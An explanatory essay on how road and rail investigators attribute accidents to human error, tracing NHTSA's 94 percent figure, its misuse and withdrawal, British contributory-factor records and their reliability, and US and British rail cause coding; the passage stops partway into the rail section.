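# Human error in transport accident statistics, and what it can and cannot say about the benefits of automation

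## Where does the claim that human error causes most accidents come from?

In accident investigation, human error means a person's action or omission that an investigator later judges to have departed from what was needed. Governments, vehicle makers and safety bodies often attribute around nine in ten road crashes to it, and shipping and aviation have their own figures of about 80 percent. The best-known version of the claim comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that regulates vehicle safety. A 2018 copy of NHTSA's *Automated Vehicles for Safety*, a web page for the general public, states as fact that "94 percent of serious crashes are due to human error" and bases its case for driverless cars on that figure.

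The argument looks like simple arithmetic. Whether it works depends on what "human error" and "due to" mean in the records behind the number.

### The terms

*The 94% Error*, an October 2020 article on Streetsblog, a US news site about street safety, describes an invented crash that illustrates three kinds of cause. At night, on a poorly lit road with a 30 mph limit, a driver doing 40 mph turns a large pickup through a green light, round a corner wide enough to take at speed, and kills someone crossing a faintly marked crosswalk on the walk signal. The immediate cause, the last thing to go wrong, is the driver's failure to give way. The poor lighting and faint crosswalk are contributing factors, meaning circumstances that made the accident more likely or worse, and one accident can have several. If the city builds all its junctions with corners like that one, its design practice is a systemic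 factor, meaning an organisational, regulatory or design condition that could contribute to other accidents too. An investigator who records only the immediate cause will write "driver error", which is correct but leaves out the contributing and systemic factors.

Driver assistance steers, brakes or warns while a human driver remains responsible, whereas an automated driving system does all the driving, within set conditions, without a human driver. NHTSA uses a scale of six levels. At Level 2, the car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but the human must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the system drives but may ask the person to take over. At Level 4, nobody on board needs to pay attention within the set conditions, and Level 5 removes those conditions. The important distinction for crash statistics is between Levels 2 and 3. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation*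 (Sierra Espeland, 2026) explains that NHTSA's crash-reporting order counts Level 2 as driver assistance and Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving.

Railways have a longer history of automation and a different vocabulary. Train protection automatically brakes a train that passes a stop signal or goes too fast, and the train may still have a driver. The grade of automation is a separate scale from 0 to 4. A street tram driven by sight is at grade 0. At grade 1, a driver controls the train, with train protection as a backup. At grade 2, the train runs itself between stations while a driver in the cab watches the line. At grade 3, the train has an attendant on board but no driver, and at grade 4 it has no staff on board.

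The last term is the Safe System approach, a road safety policy that expects people to make mistakes and designs roads, vehicles and speeds so that those mistakes do not kill anyone. The British Department for Transport's *Road Safety Strategy* (2026) traces it to Sweden in the 1980s. Supporters accept that drivers make mistakes all the time, but deny that this makes the driver the best place to intervene.

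### Before the 94 percent

People have attributed a percentage of accidents to human fault since at least 1931, when Herbert Heinrich of the Travelers insurance company published *Industrial Accident Prevention*. He attributed 88 percent of workplace accidents to unsafe acts by people, 10 percent to unsafe machinery or surroundings, and 2 percent to unpreventable causes. These shares can add up to 100 only if each accident is assigned a single cause. If a worker reaches into a machine with a missing guard and loses a finger, the accident has to be counted as either an unsafe act or unsafe machinery, even though either fitting the guard or keeping the hand back would have prevented it.

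A 2007 article in Boeing's magazine *AERO* attributed about 80 percent of airplane accidents to human error (by mechanics and air traffic controllers as well as pilots) and 20 percent to equipment. The article said the split was the reverse in the early days of flight. The human share can rise like this even if people cause no more accidents than before. If machines cause 80 accidents a year and people cause 20, and engineers then prevent 75 of the machine-caused accidents, people still cause 20, but that is now 80 percent of the remaining 25. A high human share can therefore result from reliable machines, and it does not show how often people err.

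People in shipping mostly repeat the figure as common knowledge. Seatrade Maritime's trade news item *UK Chamber takes a closer look at human error* describes human error in passing as "the cause of 80% of marine accidents". One line of citations leads back to a British research board in 1976. Krzysztof Wróbel (2021) looked for the source of the figure in *Searching for the origins of the myth*, and the title indicates that he considers it a myth.

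Still, a count based on actual investigations produced a similar figure. Researchers at the University of the Basque Country (UPV/EHU) classified marine accident reports published between 1975 and 2017 by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent investigating agency. They attributed 75 percent of the accidents to human error. The problem with the maritime figure may therefore be its source more than its size. But the 75 percent includes accidents attributed to people outside the crew, so even this better-founded figure doesn't measure how often the people on board made errors.

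On the roads, too, "nine in ten" was already an old claim when NHTSA's web page appeared. Peter Bottomley (1988), then a British transport minister, told Parliament that research from the 1970s had found human error to be a contributory factor in 95 percent of road accidents. He began the same answer by explaining that the national accident form did not collect this information.

### How a critical reason became a root cause

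The 94 percent figure comes from NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), a two-page statistical memo on a survey of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. The survey's researchers normally picked one "critical reason" per crash, the immediate reason for the event that made the collision unavoidable. They assigned it to a driver in an estimated 94 percent of crashes. Santokh Singh, who prepared the memo, warned that the critical reason was "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" or as an assignment of fault.

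Some people at NHTSA took this distinction seriously. In a December 2013 blog post, *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who writes about automated driving, noted that the agency's 2008 report on the same survey does not print the equivalent percentage, probably on purpose. Readers can still calculate it from the totals, and it comes to 93 percent. Several NHTSA officials told Smith that they deliberately avoided talking about causation in this context.

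Senior officials at the U.S. Department of Transportation used the 94 percent figure less carefully than their staff had. In September 2017, the department's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, the federal guidance for driverless vehicles, called human error the "major factor in 94 percent of all fatal crashes". According to Streetsblog, Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao told Fox Business in January 2018 that 94 percent of accidents "occur because of human error". In *AV 3.0 Summit Event* that March, Chao (2018) called human error "the root cause" of highway deaths and injuries, and a factor in 94 percent of all highway accidents. In a 2019 speech on the department's website, she applied the percentage to fatal crashes, as the 2017 guidance had.

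People who repeated Singh's finding changed both the kind of crash and the kind of cause. They called the crashes "serious" or "fatal", although Singh's memo describes a sample of crashes involving light vehicles and gives no separate figure for the serious or fatal ones. Singh defined the critical reason as often the last failure in the chain of events leading up to the crash. Chao's phrase comes close to reversing the finding, because a root cause comes at the start of that chain.

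The figure spread from Washington to the states. Streetsblog found it in a video by the national association of state highway departments, in Ohio's and Utah's promotion of automated vehicles, and in an Iowa safety campaign. Patrick McKenna, the association's president, told a Senate committee in February 2020 that human error causes over 90 percent of fatal crashes. When Streetsblog asked about the statistic, McKenna said it was meant to stress everyone's part in safety, not to assign fault. Iowa's director of traffic and safety called the statistic a way of "generalizing the results" of the study.

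Other people drew conclusions unrelated to automation. A resident of Weston, Maine, sent state legislators NHTSA's memo with written testimony arguing that vehicle inspections do nothing for safety, because drivers cause 94 percent of accidents and mechanical failure only 2 percent. But according to the memo, the survey included no detailed inspection of vehicles, and the researchers mostly judged them by eye from the outside.

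### The objections

In the post, Smith accepted that human error plays at least some part in about 90 percent of crashes and compiled several studies supporting that claim, but argued that it should not be considered alone. People can be very good drivers, nobody yet knew how well advanced automation would perform, owners can misuse automated vehicles, and automation shifts some of the error from the driver to the designer.

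A more basic complaint is that the method could hardly have produced any other result. Daniel Blower, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan, made this complaint to the historian Dan Albert, whose 2019 book was excerpted in Popular Science as *Driverless car proponents love this stat. Too bad it's a wreck*. Blower pointed out that, of the vehicle, driver and environment, the driver is the last that can do anything to avoid the crash. Albert added that thousands of people get through a badly designed junction every day without incident because they compensate for its design. The records include only the occasions when somebody failed to compensate, and in those cases the failure looks like the driver's.

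Streetsblog took up this argument in 2020, while granting that human error plays a major role as the last failure in the chain. David Zipper brought the argument to a wider readership in November 2021 with "The Deadly Myth That Human Error Causes Most Car Crashes" in *The Atlantic*. He argued that the basic mistake was to look for one cause per crash. The following month, groups including the Center for Auto Safety and the Consumer Federation of America wrote to Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg, according to Automotive Fleet's *Nation's Top Safety Investigator Calls Out DOT for Misleading Crash Stat* (2022). They asked for overdue vehicle safety standards and closer oversight of autonomous vehicles.

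The objection that got results came from inside the government, from Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB. She posted "Stop with the 94%!" on Twitter in October 2021, according to Vice, and returned to the subject at length on 14 January 2022. Four days later she told the Associated Press that the statistic was misleading and dangerous. In that interview, published by TTNews as *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading*, she complained that the number "relieves everybody else of responsibility", including the Department of Transportation. NHTSA replied that it would update the wording in the near future.

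Streetsblog's *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022), an interview with Homendy dated 31 January, reports that NHTSA quietly removed the figure after the Associated Press story and before the department published its new National Roadway Safety Strategy. The NTSB (2022) welcomed that strategy, which adopted the Safe System approach, on 27 January, so NHTSA must have removed the figure between 18 and 27 January 2022.

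The critics made two claims, and the first is much better supported. They said officials misdescribed the survey, which anyone can confirm by reading the memo. They also said the number makes the public and the authorities complacent. This is plausible, but none of the critics measured it, and Homendy supported it mainly with experience of talking to people outside the safety field. Some critics also overstated their case. Vice called the statistic "made up", but the percentage is a real survey estimate that was presented misleadingly. When Streetsblog asked what the true share was, Homendy replied that "it ain't 94 percent" and offered no other number.

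### The British figure, and who still uses it

British ministers continued to use a similar number after NHTSA had dropped its own. The Automated Vehicles Act, the legal framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain, became law on 20 May 2024. In its press release on the Act, *Self-driving vehicles set to be on roads by 2026* (2024), the Department for Transport promised that automated vehicles would make the roads safer by reducing human error, which it said "contributes to 88 per cent of road collisions". It gave no source. The match with Heinrich's 88 percent appears to be a coincidence.

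"Contributes to" is more careful than "due to", and it describes a different quantity. The American researchers normally chose one critical reason per crash. The British wording allows a collision to have several contributing factors, so the 88 percent of collisions that involve human error could also involve a bad road surface or a worn tyre. The two percentages are close, but that does not mean that one confirms the other. The careful wording was soon lost outside the government. The law firm HFW told clients in a briefing on the Act that 88 percent of collisions were "resulting from human error".

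The 88 percent figure was still in official use in 2025 and 2026. Lilian Greenwood, the minister for the future of roads, used it in her foreword to the Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles call for evidence* in June 2025, concluding that automated vehicles could "play a clear role". Simon Lightwood (2025) cited it in *Driverless Vehicles*, a written answer of 27 October, when a member of Parliament asked what assessment the government had made of automated vehicles and road safety. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL), in *Automated vehicles* (2025), also supported automation because of the part human error plays in collisions, but did not cite the figure.

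In the road safety strategy of January 2026, the Department for Transport states that approximately 9 in 10 collisions have human driver error as a contributory factor. Strictly speaking, this is compatible with the foreword, in which Transport Secretary Heidi Alexander rejects "the flawed idea that drivers alone bear responsibility". But while the endnotes for most of the other figures on that page lead to the department's casualty statistics, the endnote for this one leads to the department's own response to a consultation on self-driving vehicles. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents, in a report that RoSPA (2026) announced on 31 March, relied on wide citation in place of a source, writing that human error is "widely cited as causing almost 90 per cent of road collisions".

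### Two inferences

Basing a policy on automation on such a percentage takes two further steps. The first, which Chao takes in her speech, is to conclude that the driver is the root of the problem because human error is present in nearly every crash. The second is to conclude that removing the driver removes the accidents. RoSPA puts this cautiously, suggesting that vehicles without a human driver "could significantly improve road safety". NHTSA made a stronger claim on its old web page. It listed the costs of US crashes in 2010, including $242 billion in economic activity and $594 billion for lost life and reduced quality of life, and stated that "eliminating the vast majority of motor vehicle crashes could erase these costs". Elon Musk, in a remark that Popular Science reprints, claimed that Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, would have saved about half a million lives a year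 if every car had it.

Either inference could be true without the other. Drivers might be the root cause of most crashes, and automation might still prevent fewer crashes than expected because automated systems make errors too. Or a junction's design might be the root cause of a crash that an automated car would still have avoided by taking the corner at 15 mph.

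## How do road investigators decide that a crash was driver error?

The 94 percent figure comes from the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey, which NHTSA ran on instructions from Congress. Its researchers drove to crash scenes and normally picked one critical reason for each crash. According to NHTSA's report to Congress, *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), the agency wanted data to help engineers develop and evaluate crash-avoidance technology, such as electronic stability control and warnings for drivers who drift out of their lane. This purpose explains much of the survey's design. The researchers concentrated on the last few seconds before a crash because an engineer working on a lane-drift warning mainly needs to know what went wrong then.

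NHTSA ended the investigations on 31 December 2007. The agency says stability control and lane-departure warnings were only starting to appear in newer cars at the time, so the survey covers vehicles with much less driver assistance than today's.

### From the crash scene to the 94 percent

The researchers listened to police and ambulance radio and tried to reach each crash before the police cleared it. They accepted a crash only if it happened between 6 a.m. and midnight, an ambulance had been sent, and the police were still there when the researcher arrived. At least one of the first three vehicles involved in the crash also had to still be at the scene, and one of those three had to be a light passenger vehicle that needed towing. The researchers collected 5,471 usable crashes between July 2005 and December 2007 (later publications give 5,470).

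NHTSA then weighted the crashes to represent the whole country. Each crash's weight is 1 divided by its probability of being selected for the sample, so a crash with a 1 in 400 chance of selection counts as 400 crashes. The average weight was about 400, and the sample represents roughly 2,189,000 crashes. But the weights were very uneven. The survey's data book, *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (Singh, 2008), shows that one sampling area accounts for 4 percent of the vehicle damage records and 22 percent of the weighted total.

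According to the same data book, 21 percent of the crashes, after weighting, injured nobody and 1.9 percent killed someone. Officials who applied the 94 percent figure to fatal crashes were therefore relying on a sample that contained very few of them.

The researchers described each crash using an approach that Perchonok, of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, had proposed in 1972. It treats a crash as a simplified linear chain of events, about which the researchers recorded four things. Suppose a driver who is talking to a passenger hits a car that has stopped ahead on a wet road.

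- The movement before the crash is what the vehicle was doing just beforehand. Here it was going straight.
- The critical pre-crash event is the event that made the collision unavoidable given reasonable driving skill. Here another vehicle had stopped in the lane.
- The critical reason is the immediate reason for that event. Here it would probably be the distraction inside the car.
- The crash-associated factors are other circumstances that tend to make a crash more likely, such as the wet road.

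A crash normally had only one critical reason, but it could have any number of associated factors, which the researchers listed without judging whether they had contributed to the crash.

In the 2015 memo, NHTSA assigned the critical reason to drivers in 94 percent of crashes, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. It assigned the reason to the vehicle in 2 percent and to the environment, which includes both the road and the weather, in another 2 percent. The reason was unknown in the remaining 2 percent. The memo's counts for drivers, 2,046,000 out of 2,189,000 crashes, come to just under 93.5 percent, which rounds to 93, but the difference is well inside the margin of error.

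The memo also divides the drivers' critical reasons into types. Recognition errors, such as inattention or failing to look, made up 41 percent, and decision errors, such as taking a bend too fast or misjudging a gap, 33 percent. Another 11 percent were performance errors, where the driver oversteered or otherwise handled the car badly. The rest were "non-performance" errors, at 7 percent, and other driver errors, at 8 percent.

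The most common form of non-performance is falling asleep, but the category also covers heart attacks and other physical impairments. In the 2008 tables, these impairments were the critical reason in 133 crashes, while vehicle faults of every kind were the critical reason in 130. A driver who has a heart attack at the wheel has not made an error in any ordinary sense, yet the crash is part of the 94 percent. (An automated driving system might well have prevented it, so for some purposes it belongs there. It just isn't human error.)

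The most common code was "inadequate surveillance", which accounted for about 20 percent of the drivers' critical reasons. It means the driver failed to look, or looked and did not see. Researchers cannot observe afterwards where a driver was looking, so they have to infer it from interviews, the layout of the scene and the fact that a crash happened.

NHTSA gave the warning about cause and fault several times in the 2008 report, before Singh put it in the memo. The agency also acknowledged that choosing a single critical reason can be subjective.

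### Worn tyres, glare and a hidden stop sign

In its 2008 report, NHTSA uses one of its worked cases to illustrate a "vehicle deficiency". On a rainy afternoon, a woman in a small pickup truck tried to overtake a minivan on an urban highway. The road curved left, narrowed from four lanes to three and changed from a downhill to a steep uphill. When she shifted down and accelerated, the pickup spun, hit the concrete barrier and bounced back into the minivan. The pickup's two rear tyres had 1/32 inch of tread, less than a millimetre, and the driver said she had felt the rear end "slip".

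The researcher listed the tyres and the wet road as associated factors, but the critical reason was "too fast for conditions", which is a driver decision error. The crash therefore counts towards the drivers' share, even though NHTSA uses it as an example of a vehicle deficiency.

This coding is defensible, because the driver would probably have kept control at a lower speed. But she might also have kept control at the same speed on good tyres, and the researcher could give only one of these as the critical reason. In effect, the researcher had already chosen speed one step earlier, when picking the critical event. The list of critical events has separate entries for losing control because of speed, a poor road or a vehicle problem, and "too fast for conditions" is the natural critical reason to go with the speed entry.

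In another case, the researcher assigned the critical reason to the road. A woman was driving home from work by a route she did not normally take. Leaves and branches completely covered the stop sign at a junction, and she drove through and hit an SUV. She insisted that she had looked for a sign or signal and seen none. She was also thinking about an appointment later that evening, and the researcher recorded inattention as an associated factor, but gave the defective sign as the critical reason. Researchers could therefore choose a critical reason other than the driver's lapse when it explained the crash better.

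A third case falls between these two. A driver turned left across oncoming traffic at night because she thought she had time, although headlight glare obscured her view of the approaching car. Researchers could have chosen glare as the critical reason, as they did in 24 other crashes, but they chose the driver's misjudgement of the gap.

These three cases fit a simple rule, though they are too few to establish it. The researcher assigned the critical reason to the road when the driver could hardly have done anything about a fault in it, and to the driver when the fault made driving harder but a more careful driver might have coped. If researchers generally worked like this, they would attribute most crashes involving worn tyres or badly designed junctions to driver error, because a sufficiently careful driver can cope with most of these faults.

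### What a single reason leaves out

The lists of associated factors give some idea of how much the rule of one reason per crash removes. These are the unweighted counts in the 2008 report:

| Problem | Vehicles for which researchers recorded it | Crashes in which it was the critical reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tyres or wheels | 526 | 56 |
| Brakes | 66 | 39 |
| Wet or slick road | 1,148 | 58 |
| View blocked by road design, an object or another vehicle | 265 | 19 |
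| Road geometry or design | 110 | 3 |

The first column is too high to be the number of crashes that each problem caused. It counts vehicles, and a crash can involve several. Many of the drivers on wet roads would also have crashed on dry ones. The second column is too low because it leaves out every crash in which the problem contributed but was not the last thing to go wrong.

The number of crashes in which brakes were the critical reason was more than half the number in which researchers recorded a brake deficiency. For tyres, the proportion was about a tenth. This is probably because brakes can fail in the last seconds before a crash, whereas tyres wear down over months and then lose grip when the driver corners or accelerates, so the driver's action comes after the defect.

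The rule of one critical reason per crash also leaves out human errors, so the 94 percent figure is a poor count of them as well as of other factors. About 57 percent of the crashes involved two vehicles, and normally only one of them could receive the critical reason. In the glare case, the other driver was talking to a passenger and assumed that the turning car would stop. The researcher noted both facts but assigned no critical reason to that driver's car.

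The researchers also did not inspect the vehicles in detail, and NHTSA conceded in the 2015 memo that its figures may not represent internal faults that led to crashes. A researcher looking at a wreck from the outside will notice a bald tyre much more easily than a fault inside the engine or transmission. The survey does not show how many such faults the researchers missed, but in an older study two teams examined the same crashes, one at the roadside and one using a garage.

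### Studies that allow several causes

In the 1970s, Indiana University investigated crashes in one Indiana county under contract to NHTSA. *Tri-Level Study of the Causes of Traffic Accidents* (Treat, Tumbas and colleagues, 1979) describes the investigation's three levels of detail. Researchers collected police reports on 13,568 accidents and sent technicians to the scene of 2,258. A team that included an automotive engineer, an accident reconstruction specialist and a psychologist or sociologist investigated 420 of those 2,258 at much greater length, with a vehicle inspection in the university's garage.

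The researchers defined a cause as "a deficiency without which the accident would not have occurred", and an accident could have more than one. In one of their examples, a driver in heavy traffic notices late that the vehicle ahead has stopped, brakes, and skids into it. Investigators find that only the rear brakes worked, so they calculate what would have happened with all four working. If the car would have stopped in time even with the poorest braking to be expected from four working brakes, the brake fault is a cause. If the car would still have hit the other vehicle but more slowly, the fault only increased the severity. In either case, the investigators can also name the driver's inattention as a cause. Researchers on NHTSA's later survey would normally have had to choose between the brake fault and the inattention.

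The teams also stated how sure they were. "Certain" corresponded to about 95 percent confidence and "probable" to about 80 percent, while "possible" covered everything from 20 to 80 percent. The in-depth team reached these results, as percentages of its 420 accidents:

| Type of factor | Definite cause | At least probable | At least possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70.7 | 92.6 | 97.9 |
| Environmental | 12.4 | 33.8 | 46.0 |
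| Vehicle | 4.5 | 12.6 | 25.2 |

The second and third columns include factors that only made the impact more severe. People usually quote the figures in the second column. These add up to 139 percent, so at least a quarter of the accidents must have had factors of more than one type.

The human share in the Indiana study is almost the same as in the later survey, but the other shares are much higher. Environmental factors account for 34 percent in the Indiana study and 2 percent in the later survey, and vehicle factors for 13 percent and 2 percent. Some of this gap may reflect improvements in cars and roads over the three decades between the studies, and the Indiana researchers worked in a single county. But it's hard to believe that the environment's part in crashes fell by a factor of 17. Most of the difference probably comes from the later survey's rule that allows only one reason per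 crash.

The Indiana results also suggest roughly how much a proper vehicle inspection adds. The technicians at the scene named a vehicle factor as at least probable in 9.1 percent of their accidents, compared with 12.6 percent for the in-depth team, which had a garage. Including possible causes raises the figures to 14.7 and 25.2 percent. The comparison is imperfect because the in-depth team could examine only vehicles whose owners agreed. Still, the closer inspection did not reduce the share of accidents with a human cause, which was 90.3 percent for the technicians and 92.6 percent for the in-depth team. Investigators could name several causes for one accident, so they could find a faulty brake and still list driver error.

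Treat and colleagues acknowledged that they did not check their judgements against any external standard, and that hindsight makes accidents look more avoidable than they were. They also pointed out that a "deficiency" is always relative to some standard. Their standard was an alert, sober driver with good defensive habits, in a vehicle that performed as its maker intended, on a clear, dry road with good visibility.

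The standard investigators choose for a normal car can greatly change which causes they list. The researchers wrote that they would have listed many more vehicle causes if they had treated a car with anti-lock brakes and radar-triggered braking as normal. For example, when a distracted driver runs into the back of another car, the crash has a human cause under either standard, but it also has a vehicle cause, the lack of automatic braking, if ordinary cars are expected to brake by themselves.

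The Indiana study also suggests that the hours covered by the 2005–2007 survey may have lowered the drivers' share. Until February 1974 the Indiana teams worked only ten hours a day, and the researchers found that they had sampled too few night-time accidents and too few drunk drivers as a result. NHTSA's later survey did not cover the hours between midnight and 6 a.m., so it probably missed some of the crashes in which the driver's role was most obvious.

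British researchers who allowed a crash to have several causes found a similar share involving human factors. In 1980, Barbara Sabey and Harold Taylor of the Transport and Road Research Laboratory put that share at 95 percent, the figure Bottomley later gave Parliament. The laboratory's successor, TRL, reviewed 450 fatal collisions that happened on England's motorways and main trunk roads between 2014 and 2016. Its report, *Towards Zero 2014 to 2016 fatal collisions*, found that the known causes always included a "people" component. A share of 100 percent is of little use for deciding what to fix, because it does not distinguish one crash from another.

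Readers still look for a culprit when investigators collect more data about each crash. In the Large Truck Crash Causation Study, NHTSA and the US agency that regulates trucking investigated 967 crashes from 2001 to 2003. Each involved a large truck and at least one death or injury, and the investigators recorded up to 1,000 pieces of data per crash. The first finding listed in the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking's summary of the study was that car drivers were more often "at fault" than truck drivers when the two collided, but not by the 75-to-25 ratio that people in the industry had accepted.

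### What British police record

In Britain, figures on causes come mainly from police officers, who see far more crashes than any research team but spend much less time on each. The national collision record, STATS19, lists contributory factors rather than causes as such. According to the Department for Transport's *Guide to road safety and contributory factors*, an officer who attends a collision can select up to six factors and mark each as "very likely" or "possible". The officer does not have to investigate first, and the department describes the factors as largely subjective and dependent on the officer's skill and experience. In 2024, only 66 percent of reported collisions had both a police officer at the scene and at least one recorded factor.

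The department considers the factors sensitive, because people could read them as blame, and does not publish them for individual collisions. Researchers can apply for more detailed data under an agreement. Anyone else sees only totals, so they cannot compare the factors an officer chose with the crash itself.

From 2005, officers chose from a list of 77 contributory factors. Since November 2023, police forces have been switching at different times to a list of 37 "road safety factors" that fits the Safe System approach more closely. The old list had a group for driver or rider errors and reactions, which appears in 90 percent of reported accidents in 2019 according to Transport Scotland's *Contributory Factors*. The new list has no such group. Its headings are speed, behaviour or inexperience, distraction or impairment, road, non-motorised road users, and vehicles. Anyone who wants a new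 total for driver error will have to decide which of these to combine.

The switch also made it possible to test how much the form affects the answers. In 2022, when every force used the old list, officers recorded a factor that now falls under behaviour or inexperience in 63 percent of collisions. In 2024, officers using the new list did so in 75 percent. Road factors rose from 16 to 22 percent and vehicle factors from 4 to 6 percent. Forces that kept the old list in 2024 had results close to those of 2022, so a real change in driving is unlikely to explain the increases.

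Some individual factors changed much more. Among the 2024 collisions, officers using the old list recorded a driver passing too close in 1 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent for officers using the new one. They recorded "aggressive or dangerous or reckless" driving in 26 percent of cases with the old list and 15 percent with the new. Officers chose more factors per collision with the new list, 2.5 instead of 1.9, which explains part of the general rise but does not explain why some factors became less common.

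Interviews with police help to explain the pattern. The Department for Transport's *STATS19 collection and use*, updated in May 2026, summarises research by the consultancy Agilysis in five police areas. One participant admitted that "you do miss things… if you haven't got that far down the list". Others mentioned workload, and some factors can create extra investigative work for the officer who selects them. None of these influences is related to how the crash happened. The department accepts that five areas are too few for firm conclusions. When it added the 2025 data in July 2026, its *Guide to contributory factors (and road safety factors)* (2026) still advised caution in comparing the old factors with the new.

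### Would another investigator agree?

One way to test a coding system is to have several people code the same crash independently and compare their answers. The Indiana researchers did something similar in their meetings during the final year of data collection. Three specialists separately estimated the probability that a factor was present, and then the probability that removing it would have prevented the accident. The team averaged each set of estimates and multiplied the two averages. If the specialists were 90 percent sure that a driver had been inattentive, and gave an attentive driver a 50 percent chance of avoiding the accident, inattention scored 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. When the highest and lowest estimates were 0.4 or more apart, the team discussed the factor and rated it again.

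In NHTSA's later survey, a second trained team member reviewed each case, and then one of two regional centres checked it. This works well for catching data-entry mistakes and contradictory codes, but it is a weaker test of judgement because the reviewer works from a file the first researcher put together.

The best figures on reliability come from Britain. For the Department for Transport's *Contributory factors in fatal collisions* (2023), police forces reviewed fatal collisions from 2021 at least 18 months after they happened, when the results of full investigations, including forensic evidence, were available. They chose factors again from the same list, and the department compared the new choices with the original ones for 1,053 collisions.

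In total, officers dropped 36 percent of the original factors, and 41 percent of the final factors were new. Of the 3,585 factors that officers chose at either stage, they chose 1,600, or 45 percent, both times. The factors that changed most were those that involved an opinion of the driver. Officers dropped about half of the original entries for aggressive driving, and for being "careless, reckless or in a hurry". They dropped only 14 percent of the entries for alcohol, which a test can confirm.

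The second group had more evidence, so this doesn't measure only disagreement between investigators. The department also collected the later answers on a central spreadsheet, which may have affected them. Practice also differed between forces. London's Metropolitan Police changed very little, apparently because it already updated its records during investigations, while some other forces dropped or changed more than half of their original factors.

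Many of the additions and removals cancelled out, so the totals changed much less than the individual records, and the ranking of factors was nearly the same before and after, with a correlation above 0.9. A national percentage can therefore look stable from year to year even when much of the underlying coding is unreliable.

Most of the changes in the totals were shifts from one human failing to another. The share of collisions in which a driver or rider "failed to look properly" fell from 27 percent before the investigation to 22 percent after it. The share attributed to speed, whether over the limit or too fast for the conditions, rose from 26 to 35 percent, and the share attributed to drink or drugs rose from 15 to 20 percent. After the investigation, officers named a slippery road slightly less often. They found more vehicle defects, but these remained uncommon.

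The British evidence gives no reason to think that thorough investigation would make the share of crashes attributed to human error fall sharply, but it casts doubt on any detailed breakdown of that share, including the American split into 41 percent recognition errors and 33 percent decision errors. An officer at the roadside can easily record that a driver failed to look, but it may take months to establish that the driver was also drunk or speeding, and those findings call for different remedies. The American researchers were specialists and spent more time at the scene than most police officers do, so their breakdown is probably better than the police's first attempt, but they too relied largely on what they could see and hear that day.

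The number of causes investigators record also depends on how long they look and how many they may list. The British officers, who could list up to six factors, recorded 2.3 per fatal collision at first and 2.6 after the investigation. In an in-depth study of 903 fatal collisions in Scotland between 2015 and 2020, Transport Scotland counted 5,939 contributory factors, or 6.6 per collision.

Britain may soon have more of these deeper investigations, because the Department for Transport promised in its 2026 road safety strategy to set up a Road Safety Investigation Branch. *Road Collision Investigation Project* (Stanton, 2022) describes training investigators in one method for this work, the AcciMap, a diagram that traces an accident from the people at the scene back to the organisations and regulators whose decisions contributed to it.

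## How do rail investigators classify the causes of an accident?

As with roads, a short form covers thousands of rail accidents and long investigations cover a few. In the United States, the railroad that had the accident fills in the short form, so the company chooses the cause that goes into the national statistics. Independent public bodies carry out the long investigations, and those in Britain and the European Union (EU) list several factors at different levels.

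### The American accident return

US railroads report accidents to the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety. The FRA's *Rail Equipment Accident/Incident Report* (2019) instructs railroads to file the form after any collision, derailment, fire or similar event involving on-track equipment if the damage costs more than a set amount. That threshold was $6,700 in 2003, and *What Causes Freight Train Derailments?*, from the industry's trade body, the Association of American Railroads, puts it at $12,600. If a locomotive slowly pushes a few empty wagons off the track in a freight yard, the railroad must report a train accident when the damage exceeds the threshold, even if no one was hurt.

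Each accident gets one primary cause, as in the American road survey, but the form also has a box for a contributing cause. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Accident Cause Codes* divides the possible entries into five groups: track and structures, signals and communications, human factors in train operation, mechanical and electrical failures, and miscellaneous.

The human-factor group mostly covers train crews and yard staff. Its codes include failing to apply the hand brakes on parked wagons, and it has headings for speed, the use of switches and the physical condition of employees. No heading covers management decisions, such as how much training to give a crew or whether a line is ready to open.

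Rail investigators mostly don't count mistakes by members of the public as human error. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Accidents Cause Codes* (2019) lists a motorist who breaks the law at a level crossing under "miscellaneous", along with fog, floods and tornadoes. If the same motorist had ignored a stop sign at a road junction, the crash would probably have counted towards NHTSA's 94 percent.

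The railroad's choice of code affects both its employees and its own reputation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2009), a railroad that cites an employee's action as the primary or a contributing cause must fill in an extra form and notify the employee, who can submit a statement in reply. The extra paperwork and possible dispute give railroads a small reason to avoid blaming staff. But blaming the track may mean admitting to poor maintenance. It's hard to tell which incentive is stronger, or how much either affects the totals.

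Joseph Boardman, then head of the FRA, put the human-factor share at 38 percent of train accidents, according to METRO Magazine (2006). Ten years later, the Philadelphia public broadcaster WHYY gave a figure of 35 percent in *NTSB*. *How Safe are Freight Railroads?*, from the Association of American Railroads, an industry group, gives only changes over time. Between 2005 and 2025, the overall train accident rate fell by about 40 percent and human-factor accidents by 41 percent. If the association measured both in the same way, the share barely changed in twenty years. Applying those changes to Boardman's figure gives about 37 percent for 2025 (38 × 0.59 ÷ 0.60). This rough, unofficial estimate covers only accidents that exceed the damage threshold.

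The 37 percent figure for trains and the figure for motorists rest on different rules, so the gap between them doesn't show that train crews make far fewer mistakes. The American group covers human factors in train operation, so if an inspector overlooks a cracked rail and a train later derails on it, the railroad will probably report a track defect. A broader definition of human error would include the inspector's mistake. Trains also depend on track that the railroads maintain, and on couplings and wheels under heavy loads, so equipment can cause an accident in more ways when nobody on the train has done anything wrong.

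### Levels of cause in Britain and the EU

Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) investigates accidents to prevent more of them, and its reports distinguish three levels of cause. The immediate cause is the event or condition that led directly to the accident. Causal factors are the things that had to be present for it to happen. Underlying factors are less direct and concern management, organisation or regulation. *The Railways (Accident Investigation and Reporting) Regulations 2005* (2005), which govern RAIB's reports, use slightly different terms, requiring a report to state the direct causes, contributing factors and underlying causes.

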